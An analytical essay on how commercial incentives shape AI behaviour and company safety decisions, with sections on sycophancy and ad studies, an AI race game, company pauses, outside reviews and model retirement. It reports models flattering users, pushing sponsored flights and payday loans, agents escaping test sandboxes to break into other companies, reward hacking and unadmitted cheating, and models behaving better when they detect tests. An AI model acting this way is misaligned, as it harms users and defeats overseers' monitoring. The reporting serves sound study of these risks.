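Simulated users can't show whether real people like being misled. Later experiments have tested this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 percent of a set of Reddit posts where forum members had agreed that the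 writer was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. These are differences between the two groups' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

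A chatbot that discourages an apology also harms the other person in the quarrel. That person isn't the chatbot's customer in this conversation, so the harm is an externality. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem and want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

The chatbots in these experiments either took the user's side or told the user off, so people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. In the experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected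 by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one valued its objective advice.

Although a majority preferred sycophancy, 45.4 percent preferred something else, which is a large market for a company that wants to sell a more candid product. But companies with flattering products could keep the bigger share, and one company might offer both styles and let each user choose.

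### Chatbots that advertise

Users enjoy flattery from a chatbot, but advertising creates a more direct conflict of interest, because a sponsor may pay the chatbot's operator to recommend something worse for the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put ads in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, OpenAI's ads were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year.

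Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to act as a travel-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the booking company commission. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one for roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored one more than half the time.

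Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsored flight in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. Private companies built all four, so private ownership alone doesn't determine how readily a model favors the operator. Models that did well on one test did not always do well on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive sponsored flight, but in another test it failed 98 percent of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored.

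Some recommendations could do serious harm. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended their loans in 71 percent of trials. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender or of payday loans as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this overstated the rate by less than 2 percent.

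Users can protect themselves from some of this. Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. On the flight test, this cut sponsored recommendations by the open-weight models from 46.9 to 1.0 percent, and by the OpenAI models from 53.0 percent to zero. But a customer has to suspect a problem to think of asking. A table comparing lenders is also little use to someone who shouldn't borrow from any of them, and Maier and colleagues don't expect the request to help much with harmful products such as the loans.

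The flight tests measure what models recommend, not what people buy. To measure the effect on buyers, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in five ways:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
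|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. The labels helped readers recognise the promotion, but the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could have been due to chance.

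The readers don't seem to have ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored titles at random, so those titles were on average as good as the rest. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep theirs as anyone else. The danger is greater when the sponsor's product is worse or costs more, as with the flights.

The experiments show what an operator could gain by mixing ads into a chatbot's answers. In the book shop experiment, persuasion more than doubled the sponsors' share of choices. The experiments don't show that OpenAI or Google tells its models to steer users towards sponsors. A company can keep ads separate from a chatbot's answers, as newspapers keep them separate from articles.

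### Do users leave?

The experiments suggest that users often don't notice when a chatbot mildly flatters or misleads them. In the book shop, only 22.3 percent of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and readers rated the chatbots as more satisfying than the search engine. This weakens the common argument that competition will correct these problems because users will leave chatbots that flatter or mislead them. Users do notice extreme cases, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after it proved too flattering.

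Few readers changed their minds when Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. A book is a minor purchase, however, and people might react more strongly if they learned that a chatbot had cost them several hundred dollars on a flight.

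People also didn't tire of flattery over three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with them. The chatbot could therefore make users' lives a little worse without giving them an obvious reason to blame it. Participants couldn't switch chatbots during the study, so it didn't measure how many would have left.

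When users can see advertising, they can more easily punish the company for it by using its product less. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, hides certain ads from some users and measures how much more they use the app. Snap then estimates how strongly each user reacts to ads and uses this estimate to help choose which ads to show. This gives the company a financial reason not to annoy people, but it may also mean more ads for those who put up with them. An ad's length is a poor guide to how much it will annoy people. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), users of an AI search tool reacted worse to shorter ads than to longer ones, and then used the tool less.

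The best evidence that companies benefit from treating users well comes from their own long experiments. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a test in which Facebook sent some people only the notifications relevant to them. At first they spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they were spending more time there than people who still received every notification. A company that judged the change after a month might have dropped it.

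According to the same review, when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, half of the long-term effect on the number of daily users appears within about a month. If the effect builds up steadily at that rate, a two-week test would capture only a little over a quarter of it. Losing users can therefore lead a company to correct a harmful change if it is willing to wait for the results, but a company that needs to show growth this quarter may train its model on a signal that rewards the wrong behaviour. These results come from social media, and AI users may respond faster or slower.

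### Whether a different owner would choose a better signal

None of these experiments compared private owners with public or non-profit ones. In El and Zou's elections setting, the models competed for votes and nobody made a profit, yet the models' use of invented figures and populist language still increased. A health ministry that judged its chatbot by patient satisfaction would probably reward flattery too, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering answers more highly.

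A service funded by taxes or donations has less reason to sell recommendations, but changing the owner would not make the model less likely to follow biased instructions. The models in the flight tests followed a mild hint in their instructions, and a government that wanted its chatbot to promote the ruling party's policies could write a similar hint just as easily.

### A race between players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people recruited online to play competing companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival also chose safety and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe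 one.

The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. But they found no significant difference between groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and unsafe choices were common even at 90 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

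The payoffs help to explain this. If both players choose safety in all nine rounds of a race, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses the unsafe option just once, while the rival stays safe, wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, so this player can expect about 99 points. With a maximum of 60 percent, the player can expect about 103. A single unsafe round is therefore very tempting at either level of risk. But if the rival responds by doing the same and both end up choosing the unsafe option in every round, each can expect only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

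Players did tend to match their rival's choices. When the race was level and a player had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one who was behind was more likely to choose the unsafe option next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

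Every player in the study had a rival, so we can't tell from it how much more safely they would have played without one. The players also weren't executives, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Many players chose the unsafe option even though they could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that quickly see a rival stop are more likely to stop themselves, but openness alone did not prevent unsafe choices in this game, which had no inspectors, fines or binding promises. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and commitments next, to see whether they can keep one player's shortcut from leading the other to take one.

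## What AI companies have done when safety and revenue conflicted

Unlike players in the race experiment, who knew the chance of a setback and could lose only their own winnings, AI executives have to guess the chance, and other people would bear much of the loss. Since 2023, several decisions have become public in which the safer course would have required an AI company to give up sales, computing power or part of its lead.

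### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. It promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was expensive to keep because the same chips could have trained new products or served paying customers.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

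The promise was also limited to the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Suppose a company's capacity triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth. If a safety team keeps 20 units throughout, its share falls from 20 percent to 0.7 percent, and it gets 2 percent of the four-year total. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while giving the safety team only a small part of its computing power.

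The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to the team about chips comes from a departing leader and anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not publish the figures that would show whether it did. But the accounts agree, and they describe the early period, when the team's share should have been largest. The public announcement gave the team no enforceable right to the chips, so whoever controlled them decided who got them.

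### Shorter tests and better ratings

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, down from months previously. OpenAI was under pressure to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

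Automation can shorten a test that someone has already designed. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which may take a person weeks to find. The shorter testing period is therefore a reason for concern, but not proof that OpenAI missed anything.

That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Even with those conditions, a rival's weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to lower its own standards, as in the race models.

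OpenAI published a long account of what went wrong with its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have backed up the testers' vague concerns, so it relied on the users' favourable ratings and launched the update. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

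OpenAI later called the launch decision a mistake. It thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Williams and Carroll had found the same danger in their experiment with simulated users. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like this even if users' ratings were good.

This could happen without anyone at OpenAI putting money ahead of safety. Ratings are numerical and give some indication of future sales, while a tester's unease is hard to measure and easy to overrule. The quick withdrawal shows that public embarrassment can lead a company to correct an obvious fault. It gives less reason to expect correction of the milder flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured in 11 leading models, which users tended to like.

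### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

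Kaplan's reason is respectable, and it fits Tan's model of a race that is already under way. But Anthropic already had determined rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it came to have more to lose. Withdrawing it also makes Anthropic's later promises less believable, and so less likely to slow its rivals down.

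Since then, Anthropic has suggested a global arrangement for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

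Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it, but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also found that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. He thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Companies write prospectuses for investors, who may not want to hear about that willingness, so the document is an uncertain guide to what Anthropic will do.

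### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

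OpenAI confirmed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said it had postponed this run before starting it, though some news reports gave the impression that it had halted a huge run partway through. It gave no date for starting the run.

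The pause was a response to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

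When the monitoring raises a serious alert, staff must establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm or stop the work. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

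Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the episode as a role reversal, because Anthropic had said four days before OpenAI's announcement that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

OpenAI accepted a real cost by pausing, but only after its agents had broken into another company. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company may pause voluntarily in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The pause also did not keep the Astra models off the market for long, since Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

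### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

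*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames two faults in Anthropic's models as well as the partner's mistake. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models before it discovered what they had led to.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced a delay to the company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial"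 when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, delaying its sale by six weeks would cost roughly $0.8 billion. The actual cost could be much lower if Anthropic makes up the time later, or higher if customers move to a rival and stay there.

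The delay would probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have used in November.

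Lifland's group isn't neutral, since it wants a much longer, international slowdown, but its reasoning is sound. That reasoning also makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice, because a company that falls only a few days behind has given up little of its lead. The estimate leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the model is just as capable when it arrives.

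Two other steps in Amodei's essay may matter more. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which directly holds back products it could sell. It will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule as AI took over more of the research, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

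*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay alongside the proposals for legislation. Anthropic can change its decisions at any time, as it did in February. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about the summer's slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

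### What outside reviewers found

Companies' own accounts of their safety are hard to check. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It acknowledged several weaknesses in its case, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and behave better in them as a result.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its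 methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

If the reviewers are right, the low risk in July is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would manage a more capable model. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

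METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding it would protect Anthropic's lead and might also slow a dangerous race, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them against the removed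 evidence.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has criticized Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, is harder to answer. A nuclear inspector can close a reactor, but METR can only publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can remove any non-public evidence from them.

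A much harsher statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the company's promise to pause, which it had dropped in February.

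By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The number shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's strategy, but it does not measure how safe the company's models are or whether its rivals' are safer. A signatory might object to Anthropic building frontier models at all, and would presumably object to OpenAI and Google for the same reason.

### Cheating by privately owned models

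Tests that treat every developer's models alike allow a better comparison. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published results for 20 models on reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

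| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, part of SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Private companies built all six models, so private ownership cannot explain why one cheated in fewer than 1 percent of runs and another in more than 60 percent. The type of private owner doesn't explain much of the difference either, because Google built both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their cheating rates differ by nearly nine-tenths of the range in the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older model from Google's cheaper, faster line. Differences in training methods and in the money spent on each model must account for much of the gap.

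Private ownership can't explain why some of the models cheat more than others, because all of them are privately owned, but it could still affect how much they all cheat. To find out whether it raises the general level of cheating, researchers would need an equally capable model from a public developer, and none exists. The results do show that an investor-owned company can build an agent that rarely cheats on these tasks.

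OpenAI and Anthropic, both public benefit corporations, built the seven models that cheated least. Two companies are too few to show that their legal form was the reason. Both also sell agents to businesses, which don't want an assistant that deletes other people's files. Trout expects markets to correct this kind of fault because it harms the customer.

The ranking also needs independent confirmation. Gray Swan is a commercial company, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. The lowest score, an average of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios, is based on very few events. The model could have cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others, so a slightly different set of tasks might change the order at the top. The gap between the top and the bottom is too wide for such a change to explain.

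Harder tests can bring out cheating even in models from careful companies. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Did the incidents make safety worth paying for?

Sales figures don't show that the security incidents of 2026 made customers value safety more. If they had, companies with a poor record should have lost business or had to lower their prices. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic reported its own incidents at the end of that month. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent over three months to $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

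Mowshowitz thought this was slow by Anthropic's standards and that the company had struggled against OpenAI and others. He attributed this to dislike of several of its recent models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model, a possible summer dip in demand, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He did not mention the break-ins as a cause. Some customers therefore seem to have moved towards OpenAI just after its agents had caused the most notorious incident of the year. The comparison is imperfect because both companies had incidents, but it gives no sign that buyers punished the company with the worse one.

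Incidents can cost a company money even if its customers don't care. After a break-in, OpenAI stopped two weeks of training, rebuilt parts of its research systems and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Like the owner of a reactor that has to shut down, it now has a strong financial reason to prevent another incident.

Employees may put more commercial pressure on AI companies than customers do. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The story favors his own company, and he gives no figures. But leading researchers are hard to replace, so their opinions can affect a company's profits in a way that one subscriber's cannot. OpenAI researchers were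 among those who signed the July 2026 letter asking for a coordinated slowdown.

Insurance has not made AI companies pay in advance for the largest risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages dealt with risks to the business. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors could read these warnings and still bought shares in record amounts. They may have thought such a disaster unlikely, or reasoned that it would make their shares worthless whichever company they had invested in.

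The incidents therefore increased the value of security against break-ins that embarrass the company and interrupt its research, but there is little evidence that customers or investors now pay more for safety in general.

### Whether special corporate forms changed the decisions

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Nearly all of them threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The board did not cite a particular safety decision, so this was not a direct conflict between safety and revenue, but it showed that the board could not use its full legal control against the wishes of the staff and the main investor.

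A non-profit still controlled OpenAI when the Superalignment team was short of chips, when testers complained that they had only days for testing, and when the company launched the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety committee has had the authority to delay a release since September 2024, and kept it through the reorganisation of October 2025. OpenAI's announcement of the August 2026 pause mentions neither the committee nor the foundation that appoints the directors, so there is no public evidence that either caused the pause.

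Anthropic had its Long-Term Benefit Trust both in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause, and in November, when it delayed its next model. The trust alone can't explain why the company acted differently the second time. Founder control may have mattered more, because shareholders who disliked the delay could not easily overrule the founders. Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, which has no public-benefit structure, and a founder can use such power to speed up as well as slow down.

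Anthropic was under little financial pressure when it made its choice, since it had plenty of cash even before it raised more from the public. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors should find out whether the people with authority to stop a release would keep it after a missed revenue target. Cohn and Wardlaw's injury records give reason to doubt that they would, because workplaces became more dangerous when their owners' cash flow shrank. Anthropic has not yet had such a shortfall as a listed company.

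### Why well-known cases cannot give a rate

Counting these cases would not show how often AI companies neglect safety. They became known because someone leaked them, an incident exposed them or a company chose to announce them, and decisions that become known in those ways are not typical.

Suppose a company has serious doubts about 50 launches, delays 40 and goes ahead with 10, so it ignores its doubts 20 percent of the time. If employees leak five of those 10 launches and the company publicises only two of the delays, the public hears of seven cases, and the company seems to have ignored its doubts in 71 percent of them. If only one launch leaks and the company publicises 10 delays, the figure falls to 9 percent, even though the company behaved the same way.

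The known cases also come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a lot about safety and have many former employees who speak publicly. Even a very careless company would rarely appear among them if it made no promises and explained none of its decisions.

Companies could provide much better evidence by regularly reporting how much computing power and staff time they gave to safety, how long testers had before each launch, and how many launches they delayed. Researchers could then see whether these figures fell when a rival released a strong model or when money ran short. They could also compare the change in Anthropic's figures after its stock-market listing with the change at companies whose ownership stayed the same over that period. The results would still be uncertain because there are so few companies to compare.

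The figures would need a common definition of safety, because research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, and a company could call much of its product development safety work. It would also have to be clear what total each percentage refers to. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it monitors. If those models used half of the computing power that OpenAI uses to run models, and running models took 40 percent of its total, the monitoring would equal only 4 percent of the total.

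Figures on safety spending would show whether companies cut safety work when it becomes expensive, which the public record cannot show. Even perfect figures would not show whether 4 percent was too little. To judge that, someone would have to estimate how much harm the next dollar of safety spending would prevent, including harm to people who never bought the product.

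## How long AI products last, and why they are withdrawn

An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them would work as well in ten years as it does today. But most customers never receive a copy. For them, a model is durable only if the company keeps it available and doesn't change its behaviour, and if someone could still run it after the company closed.

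### Retirement policies and lifetimes

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it switches off a generally available model and three months for specialised versions, but it may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud sets a model's retirement date after it releases the next stable version, and closes the old model to new customers a month before retirement.

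The table shows how long some models lasted in their makers' own APIs. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the period starts on the date in the model's technical name, which can be a few weeks before its release.

| Model | Company | Withdrawal | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
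| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | January 2027 (planned) | 30 months | 92 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | January 2027 (planned) | 21 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | June 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
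| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | October 2026 | 2 months | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | December 2026 (planned) | 2 months | 14 days |

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired eleven models from the Claude 3 generation onwards, after a median of 14 months. The three original Claude 3 models lasted between 17 and 25 months, and the four retired models of the Claude 4 generation between 12 and 14 months. These figures may exaggerate the decline in lifespan, because any newer models that last longer have not been retired yet and so aren't counted.

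OpenAI's models can last longer in the API than in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, but developers can use it through the API until April 2027. OpenAI also seems to have broken its own policy of giving six months' notice before removing models from the API. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 three months later. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave neither reason in its list of retirements. OpenAI's community forum has a thread complaining of a shutdown "without required notice".

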